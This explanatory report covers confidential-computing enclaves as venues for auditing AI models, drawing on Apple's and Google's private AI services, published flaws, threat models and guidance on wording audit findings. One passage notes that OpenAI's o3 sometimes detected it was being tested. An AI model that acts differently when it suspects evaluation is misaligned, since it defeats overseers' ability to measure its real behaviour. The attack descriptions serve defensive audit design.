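Apple's own servers meet these requirements without a confidential virtual machine. Apple signs all the code on the server, and the attestation covers all of it. The servers run a reduced version of Apple's usual operating systems, without a remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Apple's Secure Enclave is a small security processor that guards the server's keys, and the model does not run inside it.

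### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a Mac to summarise an email. Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that macOS 15.4 proofread text locally but sent summaries to PCC. The request goes roughly like this:

1. The Mac holds a long-lived token that proves it may use PCC, and exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens. Apple signs both kinds with blind signatures, which means it doesn't see what it is signing and can't later match a token to an account.
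2. A load balancer offers the Mac a small set of servers that are probably free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a particular person to a particular server.
3. The Mac checks each server's certificate and attestation. It rejects any server whose measurements don't match a release in Apple's public log.
4. The Mac encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.
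5. The request travels through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the Mac's internet address but can't read the request, while Apple's gateway sees a one-time token but not the address.
6. A server decrypts the email, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns an encrypted summary.
7. The server deletes the data. It also recycles the memory areas that handle user data from time to time, in case something was left behind. When the security processor restarts, it changes the disk's encryption key, so nobody can read what was on the disk before.

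Cryptography can prevent the wrong server from reading an email, but it can't make the intended server delete the email afterward. Dittmar and colleagues point out that deletion depends on the server's software.

Apple accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a running server. It therefore photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors. It also limits what an attacker would gain from one compromised server.

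For example, suppose devices encrypted each request for five servers picked at random from 1,000 (these numbers are invented). An attacker who controlled one server could decrypt at most 0.5% of requests. If someone sent 500 requests, the attacker would still have a 92% chance of being able to decrypt at least one, but couldn't choose whose requests to read.

### How outsiders can check it

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release and records each release's measurements in a public transparency log. It may publish the image up to 90 days after the log entry, so a release could handle private requests for three months before researchers see it. That delay would be far too long for a one-week audit, which could end before researchers saw the software it used.

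Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced in October 2024 that anyone with a suitable Mac could study the system. Apple's Virtual Research Environment runs the server software in a virtual machine, with small changes to the kernel and the start-up process. Researchers can check the log, start a particular release, query a demonstration model, and modify the software to see what breaks.

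Apple has also released source code for some important parts, under a licence that limits its use. They include the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces those checks, and the filter that decides which log entries may leave a server. Researchers who find flaws can earn substantial rewards:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
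| Running any code on a server, with any permissions, through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Reading a user's request data through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Reading sensitive user data from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation doesn't cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a configuration mistake | $50,000 |

Apple has not released the full source code for Private Cloud Compute, and outsiders can't rebuild the published images from source. The compiled programs also lack symbols, the function names that would help a researcher understand the code. Outsiders can't run their own programs on the production servers or inspect the production models.

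Apple doesn't offer a public interface to its PCC model, so Dittmar and colleagues switched off security features on a Mac and sent PCC their own questions. Between December 2025 and early March 2026, they ran two standard knowledge tests. Each long-lived token allowed only about 1,000 requests a day, so they collected tokens from several devices. They repeated some questions during this period and got the same answers, which suggests the model hadn't changed. A regulator could use a similar method to check a deployed model for changes, though a few repeated questions would miss many kinds.

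### Flaws that researchers have found

The most serious published flaw was in the first program that runs on a PCC server. This program unpacks other software with full privileges, but it didn't check the file paths inside an archive, so a specially made archive could put files elsewhere on the disk. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, a researcher at Sentry Security used this flaw to plant a settings file that made the logging service send its records to the researcher's server.

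The reported leak exposed information about requests, such as which app made them, how long the prompts were and how quickly the model responded. The attestation did not change, because it covered the installed software but not the settings files on the writable disk. Trail of Bits had found the same kind of gap in WhatsApp's system. In an audit, such a leak could reveal which questions the model refused, since refusals tend to be short.

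The researcher received $150,000. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, the public record of the flaw, an attacker would have needed a privileged position in the network, and Apple fixed the problem in release 5E290.3. The researcher tested the attack only in the Virtual Research Environment, which helped an outsider find a flaw that attestation would not have revealed.

Dittmar and colleagues found smaller problems in how PCC handled tokens. They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. PCC also accepted one-time tokens from a different Mac, although Apple had documented a check for this. The published source code checked the long-lived token's signature, but the real servers apparently skipped that check.

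These findings show why partial source code is weak evidence of how a live service behaves, though none of them let the researchers read anyone's requests. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Apple now also uses PCC to develop photographs for Apple Reference Image, a feature that helps prove a picture came from a real iPhone camera. The server has to see the raw picture, and its attestation doesn't prove that the software keeps no copy.

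To demonstrate this, Husain and Nguyen built a simple imitation of PCC with two approved programs. Both processed 27 photographs, passed the same checks and returned identical files, but one secretly kept a gradient from a small neural network. If the network's first layer has weights W, biases b and input x, and its error is ℓ, then for each row i

∂ℓ/∂W<sub>i</sub> = (∂ℓ/∂b<sub>i</sub>) · x.

Dividing the gradient for one row of weights by the gradient for its bias recovers the input. Husain and Nguyen recovered 64 × 64 versions of the photographs almost perfectly from about 48 KB of saved data each. A colour picture of that size contains 12,288 numbers, or 49,152 bytes at four bytes per number, so the gradient effectively contained a copy of the picture.

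The experiment was almost certain to succeed, because Husain and Nguyen approved the dishonest program themselves. They don't claim that Apple runs such a program, and researchers who examined the published images might catch one. But an auditor should not treat correct answers as evidence that the software kept no copy of the questions. Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting what the program can store and send out.

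### PCC in late 2026

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. In June, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding tasks would run on Google Cloud, on servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still runs its own servers alongside them. According to InfoQ (2026), the companies have not said which Google Cloud regions Apple is using or how much capacity.

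Apple built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes the model behind the new Siri as a custom version of Gemini. Apple prefers to call the models its own. MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* reports that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said Google Assistant contributed nothing to the new Siri. Both descriptions can be true, since Apple could adapt Google's model technology without using Google's consumer products.

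The Google Cloud version is more relevant to an audit than the original because one company's software now runs on another company's machines. Apple doesn't rely on the confidential virtual machine alone:

- The host's firmware and operating system are also subject to Apple's rules on public inspection and administrator access. This should make it harder for a hostile hypervisor to spy on the virtual machine.
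- Apple keeps a ledger, similar to a transparency log, of every Google Cloud machine in the system.
- For any component that could leak user data, the attestation depends on keys from at least two independent vendors. A single stolen Intel key, like the one in the TEE.fail attack, should therefore not be enough.
- A separate confidential virtual machine, which receives no outside input, holds the attested keys.

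Apple alone decides which software its devices will accept. In June it said it would gradually introduce the full set of protections during a summer preview, and it promised an updated security guide later in the year.

### Google's service and an open alternative

Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for devices such as its Pixel phones. Google's cloud customers can't yet use TPUs for confidential computing, but Google says the TPU servers behind this service run only attested programs and give administrators no access.

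Google hired the security company NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute system. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work: 21 on the architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on the public report. The components included the encryption software, the server that receives requests, the relay that hides users' addresses, and the transparency log. The review did not cover the AMD-based confidential computing platform or the phone apps, so it provides little evidence about whether the enclaves themselves are secure.

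The reviewers found that timing differences in the relay might let an attacker identify a user under certain conditions, though they considered this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users at once makes such an attack difficult. The reviewers also found flaws that could let an attacker block legitimate users or might weaken the encryption protocol, and they rated the overall risk of these flaws as low.

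Anderson and colleagues' description of the architecture matters more for an audit. A user's phone encrypts the request with a public key that Google builds into the app, without checking the server's attestation itself. A central Google system called Borg Prime checks the attestation before the server can have anything decrypted. A single dishonest employee would find it hard to get around this check, but Google as a company could make Borg Prime approve a server that copies the data. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the risk to users is well controlled "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

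They consider that limitation unavoidable because Google also builds the TPUs that process the data. A phone user who worries mainly about hackers and rogue employees may accept it, but an auditor testing a Google model could not, because Google would be vouching for itself.

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an attempt to provide similar protection with hardware that anyone can buy. Its open-source prototype runs a small Llama model on an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100. The user's software checks a combined attestation for both chips before it sends an encrypted prompt. A gateway that cannot read the prompt forwards it to the server, which wipes the request's data before the answer leaves. The extra steps added less than 10% to the time the GPU spent on a request, excluding the slowdown from the confidential hardware itself.

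| System | Who makes the main chips | Who runs the servers | Who checks the attestation | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's servers | Apple | Apple | The user's device | Software images and some source code |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Google | The user's device | Apple promises all software images |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google, with AMD for some servers | Google | Google's central system | Hashes of the software and some open-source parts |
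| OpenPcc | Intel and NVIDIA | Any provider | The user's software, with help from a third party | Source code that outsiders can rebuild |

*OpenPcc* criticises Apple and Google because, in both systems, the company that runs the service also controls the hardware that attests to it. The paper's comparison table contradicts this by rating Google as fully separating the two roles. The criticism is fair for Google's service and for PCC on Apple's own servers, but it applies less to PCC on Google Cloud, where Intel and NVIDIA supply some of the attestation evidence.

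### What an audit could borrow

Gloria Z argues that audits could build on commercial services like these. An auditor verifies an attestation much as a user's phone does, and companies that sell privacy have a financial reason to improve the technology. These services cover the auditor's side of the problem, because test questions need much the same protection as a user's prompts.

An audit enclave would have to let an auditor examine the model's activations without letting them take the developer's weights. PCC doesn't have to do this, because Apple's customers receive only ordinary answers. Apple is also the only party that approves PCC's software. For an audit, the simplest change would be to accept a software image only if both the developer and the auditor have signed it.

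An audit could copy Apple's ban on administrator access almost unchanged, along with its rule that only log entries specified in advance may leave a server. The regulator and the developer should examine even harmless-looking entries, such as the length of each answer.

Copying Apple's log, research environment and bug bounty would be more useful if a regulator used the same basic software image for many audits. Outside researchers might then examine the image, especially if the regulator paid them for finding flaws, and they could attack it using dummy weights and invented questions. Apple's example also suggests that a developer might release its compiled serving software while keeping its models secret, although competitors could still learn something from the compiled code.

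Hiding who sent a request would do little to protect the main test, because all the questions go to one machine that an attacker can already identify, perhaps for more than a week. Anonymity would be more useful afterwards, when the regulator checks the public service. If the regulator's questions arrived through a relay with anonymous tokens, the developer couldn't recognise the regulator's account and send its questions to a better-behaved model. The developer might still recognise the questions from their wording, unless the software that routes requests can't read them, as in PCC.

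PCC can also delete each request right after answering it. An enclave used for an audit has to store the questions and answers until they have been marked, and perhaps longer if the developer disputes the result. A break-in near the end of an audit could therefore expose the whole test.

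## Judging what must still be trusted

An enclave audit ends with a signed result, and anyone who wants to rely on it has to decide how much the signature is worth. The score may be false despite a valid signature, if someone forged the attestation, and a true score may come from a bad test. Going through a finished audit in this order helps to keep the two problems apart:

1. Collect the chips' reports and certificates, the reference values, the signed result and the record of every run, including those that stopped early.
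2. Repeat the checks, and look for hardware flaws that have become public since the test.
3. List everyone who could have defeated the audit, and ask what each would have gained.
4. Look for a company that appears on the list more than once.
5. Judge the test as if it had run on an ordinary computer.
6. Write a finding that leaves out every claim the evidence doesn't support and names the parties the reader has to trust.

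If step 2 reveals a new flaw, the auditor can repeat some of the questions on other hardware to check the score. The auditor should also assume the questions may have leaked and stop using the most sensitive ones.

A check can fail even when no one has cheated. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on agreements between rival states, notes that a hash mismatch may result from deliberate evasion, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. It recommends that both sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to establish the cause.

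### Who could still defeat the audit

| Party | What could go wrong | Who is harmed | Would anyone notice? | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Someone certifies a key for an enclave that doesn't exist, or the chip has a hidden flaw | Both sides, and anyone who relies on the score | Probably not | Recording the chip's key in advance; a second signer |
| Host | It taps the memory or attacks with privileged software | Mainly the side with no ties to the host | Rarely | A host with no stake in the result; joint custody |
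| Firmware supplier | It puts a backdoor in firmware that outsiders can't rebuild | Both sides | Only if someone reverse engineers the firmware | Virtual firmware that both sides have built; for the chip's own firmware, only minimum versions |
| Verification service | It approves a report that it should reject | The side that relied on it | Yes, if someone checks the chip's own report | Each side doing its own verification |
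| Code reviewers | They miss a flaw or a hidden channel | The side whose secrets the code handles | Perhaps months later | Professional review; a sandbox; trial runs with planted faults |
| Test writers | The questions or the scoring don't measure what the finding claims | The public, or the developer if the score is unfairly bad | Yes, if other experts may see the test | Outside review of the test; reading transcripts |
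| Developer | It loads a better-behaved model than the one it sells | The public | Not from the audit alone | Committing to a hash; checks on the public service |

The verification service is easy to overlook because several parties may contribute to its result. Google Cloud lists separate roles for vouching for the hardware, supplying the reference values and setting the verifier's rules. A customer can also misread a correct result. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Confidential Space and warned that customers who forget to check for "STABLE" in Google's signed token might let a debug version of the system into their accounts on Amazon's cloud. Google had documented the check, but the reviewers doubted that every reader would see why it mattered.

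Firmware is a particular problem on rented machines. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, found in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that no cloud provider let customers check the full start-up sequence of a confidential virtual machine. Some providers ran the virtual TPM, which records that sequence, outside the protected machine and next to the hypervisor. Customers who rent a whole physical server can close these gaps, but ANSSI warns that this takes expert engineering.

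Step 4 matters because several rows of the table may depend on one company's good behaviour. In the Gemini pilot, Google filled four of the roles.

### The chip maker's keys

A verifier trusts a report because a chain of certificates links the key that signed it to the chip maker. Anyone who controls the keys that sign those certificates can vouch for an enclave that does not exist. They could certify a key made on an ordinary computer and use it to sign a report with the expected measurement, which would pass every check the verifier normally makes. TEE.fail forges reports the same way, but it first requires opening a real server and extracting its key.

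Gloria Z considers how chip makers safeguard their keys as important as any other part of the system, and Trask and colleagues accept that mishandling the keys would break the root of trust. No forgery made with a chip maker's own certification keys seems to have become public.

A forger who holds certification keys doesn't need a copy of any chip's own secrets, but those keys alone can't open an enclave that is already running, because the chip generated that enclave's memory key at random. The forger has to intercept secrets meant for the real enclave, which usually requires help from the host or from someone who controls the network. Trask and colleagues consider this collusion unlikely, and they are probably right that a cloud company and a chip maker would have little to gain from it. But both may answer to the same government, which could order each of them to do its part. ANSSI's list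 of possible attackers includes those powerful enough to coerce suppliers.

When an audit uses one known machine, recording its chips' public keys before the test is a simple precaution that would help a great deal. During the inspection, the two sides could unplug the network, have each chip sign a report, and write down the public key it used. In the test they would accept only those keys, so a newly certified key would fail even if its certificate named the right chip. They would have to do the same for the GPUs, since NVIDIA has its own certification keys, and repeat it after any firmware update that changes a chip's key. The precaution doesn't help if someone has copied the chip's own secret.

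### Four remedies and how ready they are

**Using chips from two makers** is possible today. The auditor could run the test once on an Intel machine and once on an AMD machine, and a forger would have to deceive the verifier about both to pass off a false score. But the secrets would be less safe, as with using several hosts. Both machines would probably also use NVIDIA GPUs, so NVIDIA would remain a single point of failure.

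*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design for rival states that doesn't require a chip both sides trust. Each side brings its own processors to a guarded site, both sets do the same calculation, and a verdict leaves only if their results agree. Optical splitters, which are little more than strands of glass fused together, copy everything that leaves so that each side can check it. An inspector can examine a splitter under a microscope, but checking a processor this way isn't realistic. Because the secrets never leave the site, walls and guards protect them from the other side's chips. The design is still a draft, and nobody has built it.

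**Additional signers** have made the most progress. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a check that links an Intel attestation to Google's data centres. A tool reads the processor's identifier from the certificate and looks it up in a public register, which gives the machine's location and the date Google last renewed its attestation certificates. The tool also confirms that the report belongs to the customer's virtual machine. Flashbots already uses the register in its verification software, but would prefer Intel's ownership endorsements (POEs) because any hosting company could issue them. The specification by Bronk and colleagues was still a draft in July 2026.

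Both methods help against someone who runs a real chip in a basement. They help much less against a dishonest certifier, who could rent a machine from Google and copy its identifier into a forged certificate, so that the lookup succeeds. A second signer protects against this only if it signs the verifier's fresh random number with its own key, as the TPM does in DCEA. Apple's requirement for keys from two independent vendors seems to have the same aim.

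**Open chip designs** would let outsiders look for flaws and backdoors. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But these are security components and could not run a large model. According to Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs*, building a fully open enclave "will take time", and hardly anyone has tried to build the alternatives academics have proposed.

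A published design also doesn't show what the factory made. Bellemare (2024) suggests in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* imaging finished chips and comparing them with the design. But researchers have built a hardware backdoor by changing only the chemical impurities in some transistors, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review of that work found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

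One reader replying to Gloria Z on the forum LessWrong suggested a cheaper step, which is to require chip makers by law to show their designs to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. That would leave the factory unchecked, but a regulator would not have to wait for a new industry.

**Keys from physical variation** spare the maker from having to choose a secret key and burn it into the chip, so it has no list of keys that could leak. No two chips are exactly alike, and a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF) turns the tiny differences into a key. *qtee Moving Towards Open Source & Verifiable Secure-through-Physics TEE Chips* (Bailey, Breckenridge and Bellemare, 2024) lists three main problems with enclaves: the lack of proof that root keys haven't leaked, the lack of proof of how a chip was made, and the dependence on central attestation services.

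Gloria Z sees PUFs as the possible exception to the rule that users must trust whoever supplies the keys. That seems too hopeful for ordinary customers, who would still need a certificate to know that a key came from a PUF and not from a laptop. An audit wouldn't need the certificate if both sides recorded the key at the inspection. But the technology isn't ready. *Introduction to PUFs* describes a field in which researchers keep proposing new designs and breaking existing ones.

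### Three verdicts on the same technology

ANSSI gives the harshest verdict, that confidential computing can't protect data against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It considers four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the chip maker or its suppliers. Against another customer, it recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defence. Against an administrator, it says enclaves are the only hardware protection on the market, but too many attacks are known for anyone to rely on them. Chip makers themselves exclude the other two kinds of attacker from their threat models.

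There is also no official certificate to rely on. Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, has no profile for enclaves that run code remotely, and none of the main platforms has gone through an evaluation. ANSSI advises anyone who distrusts the host to choose a provider they trust, or to run the enclave on dedicated hardware in a controlled building.

Gloria Z's essay, written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also calls today's enclaves "unacceptably vulnerable" for a treaty between states. But it describes the security issues as "numerous and fixable", because engineers know how to deal with most of them and AI will speed up the work. The main problem it identifies is that outsiders can't audit the hardware, and above all that a few companies create and certify the keys.

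Trask and colleagues are the most confident, since they assume that the host and the chip maker have too little incentive to collude. ANSSI describes nearly the same assumption, but only as a simplification. It objects that cloud providers often put their own code inside the enclave and may then not need the chip maker's help.

| | Attacker in mind | Verdict on current enclaves | Consequence for an audit |
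|---|---|---|---|
| Trask and colleagues | A cloud company that the chip maker won't help | Strong protection | A commercial cloud is acceptable |
| ANSSI | An administrator who targets one customer | Useful extra layer, not enough alone | Use a trusted host or guarded hardware |
| Gloria Z | A state with access to the chips and influence over their makers | Not good enough yet, but fixable | Open up the hardware and spread the keys among more parties |
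| *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* | A state working with all its companies | Commercial enclaves are unlikely to be trusted | Each side brings its own chips |

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different attackers. If a regulator rents a machine from a company with no stake in the result, the hostile administrator ANSSI describes is unlikely to be present, and Trask and colleagues' assumption is reasonable. But if the developer hosts the test, the administrator works for the company being tested, and ANSSI's warning fully applies. Joint custody follows ANSSI's advice almost exactly.

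Rival states are a different case, partly because punishment works less well on them. The working paper assumes a "covert adversary", who cheats only when it expects to get away with it. Such an adversary is deterred if

p × C > G,

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the gain from cheating. Suppose that a false pass is worth €200 million to a company, and that getting caught would cost it €2 billion. Any chance of detection above 10% should then be enough. A state that values a secret lead at €50 billion and expects €40 billion in sanctions would cheat even if detection were certain. (All these figures are invented.)

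The formula also suggests that a domestic regulator can trust the score more than the secrecy of its questions. A developer that falsifies a score risks exposure whenever someone repeats the test. Someone who copies the questions from the machine's memory may leave no trace, so p is close to zero and the size of the fine hardly matters. The regulator therefore has to rely on guards and inspections to keep the questions secret.

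Opinions on whether AI treaties can be verified depend on how much new equipment people expect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls its "treaty-grade" level of assurance infeasible today. Neither source suggests that an ordinary rented enclave would be enough to verify a treaty.

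*Auditor in a box* separates the technical question of how to secure a system against a particular adversary from questions of process, such as how two parties agree on what the system should do and what happens when it is wrong. The process questions are the same whoever the adversary is, so friendly audits are good practice for hostile ones, even when the friendly audits run on hardware that a rival state would reject.

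### A sound venue and a good test

An attestation can show that certain software processed certain weights and questions and produced a certain score. Its signature would still be valid if the answer key were wrong or the scoring program counted every refusal as a lack of knowledge. The attestation also does not show that the model behaved as it would in use. The model may have detected that it was being tested, as OpenAI's o3 sometimes did, and the public version may have tools and instructions that the audited one lacked.

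*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels of assurance. Using an enclave does not by itself raise an audit's level. At the lowest level, auditors question the model for a few weeks and take most of what the company says on trust. They can miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company deliberately hides. The second level takes months, and auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. The third adds years of continuous monitoring, and the fourth is meant to withstand active deception.

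A three-week enclave test that examines only the model's answers would still be at the lowest level, however good its cryptography. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. The enclave in the 200-hour example cost at most $22,400 to rent, so a regulator that can afford the audit can usually afford the enclave. It should worry less about the rent than about putting so much effort into the enclave that too little is left for the test.

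### Wording the finding

A press release might announce that "a secure, independent audit has proved the model safe". Almost every word of that goes beyond the evidence. A finding for an invented audit could instead read:

> From 2 to 10 November 2026, the auditor gave 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks to the model whose weights have the hash 3FA9, using the system prompt and settings with the hash C410. The agreed scoring program judged that the model gave usable help with 12. The auditor read 80 of the answers, 30 of them picked at random, and agreed with the program about all 80. The test ran on one machine at a university computing centre. The auditor and the developer inspected the machine, built its software separately, and checked signed reports from its AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs. The result depends on the security of those chips and their makers' keys, and on nobody having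 tampered with the machine after the inspection. The auditor could not read part of the developer's code. An automatic check found only approved operations there, but could not show whether the code treated test questions differently from others. The auditor did not test the model with tools or examine whether it recognised the test. The developer states that it offers the public the same weights, system prompt and settings, but the auditor has not verified this. The finding expires on 10 May 2027, or earlier if the developer changes any of them.

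The first paragraph gives a count without a verdict so that readers can decide whether 12 is too many. If the requests were a random sample of a larger set, the model would probably help with between 0.7% and 2.1% of that set. Real attackers don't choose requests at random, so the range is a poor guide to how often a determined one would succeed.

A clean result needs even more care. If the model had helped with none of the 1,000 requests, the true rate in the larger set could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The auditor should therefore not write that the model "cannot" help with cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a better wording, which gives the length of the test and the kind of access before the finding: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".
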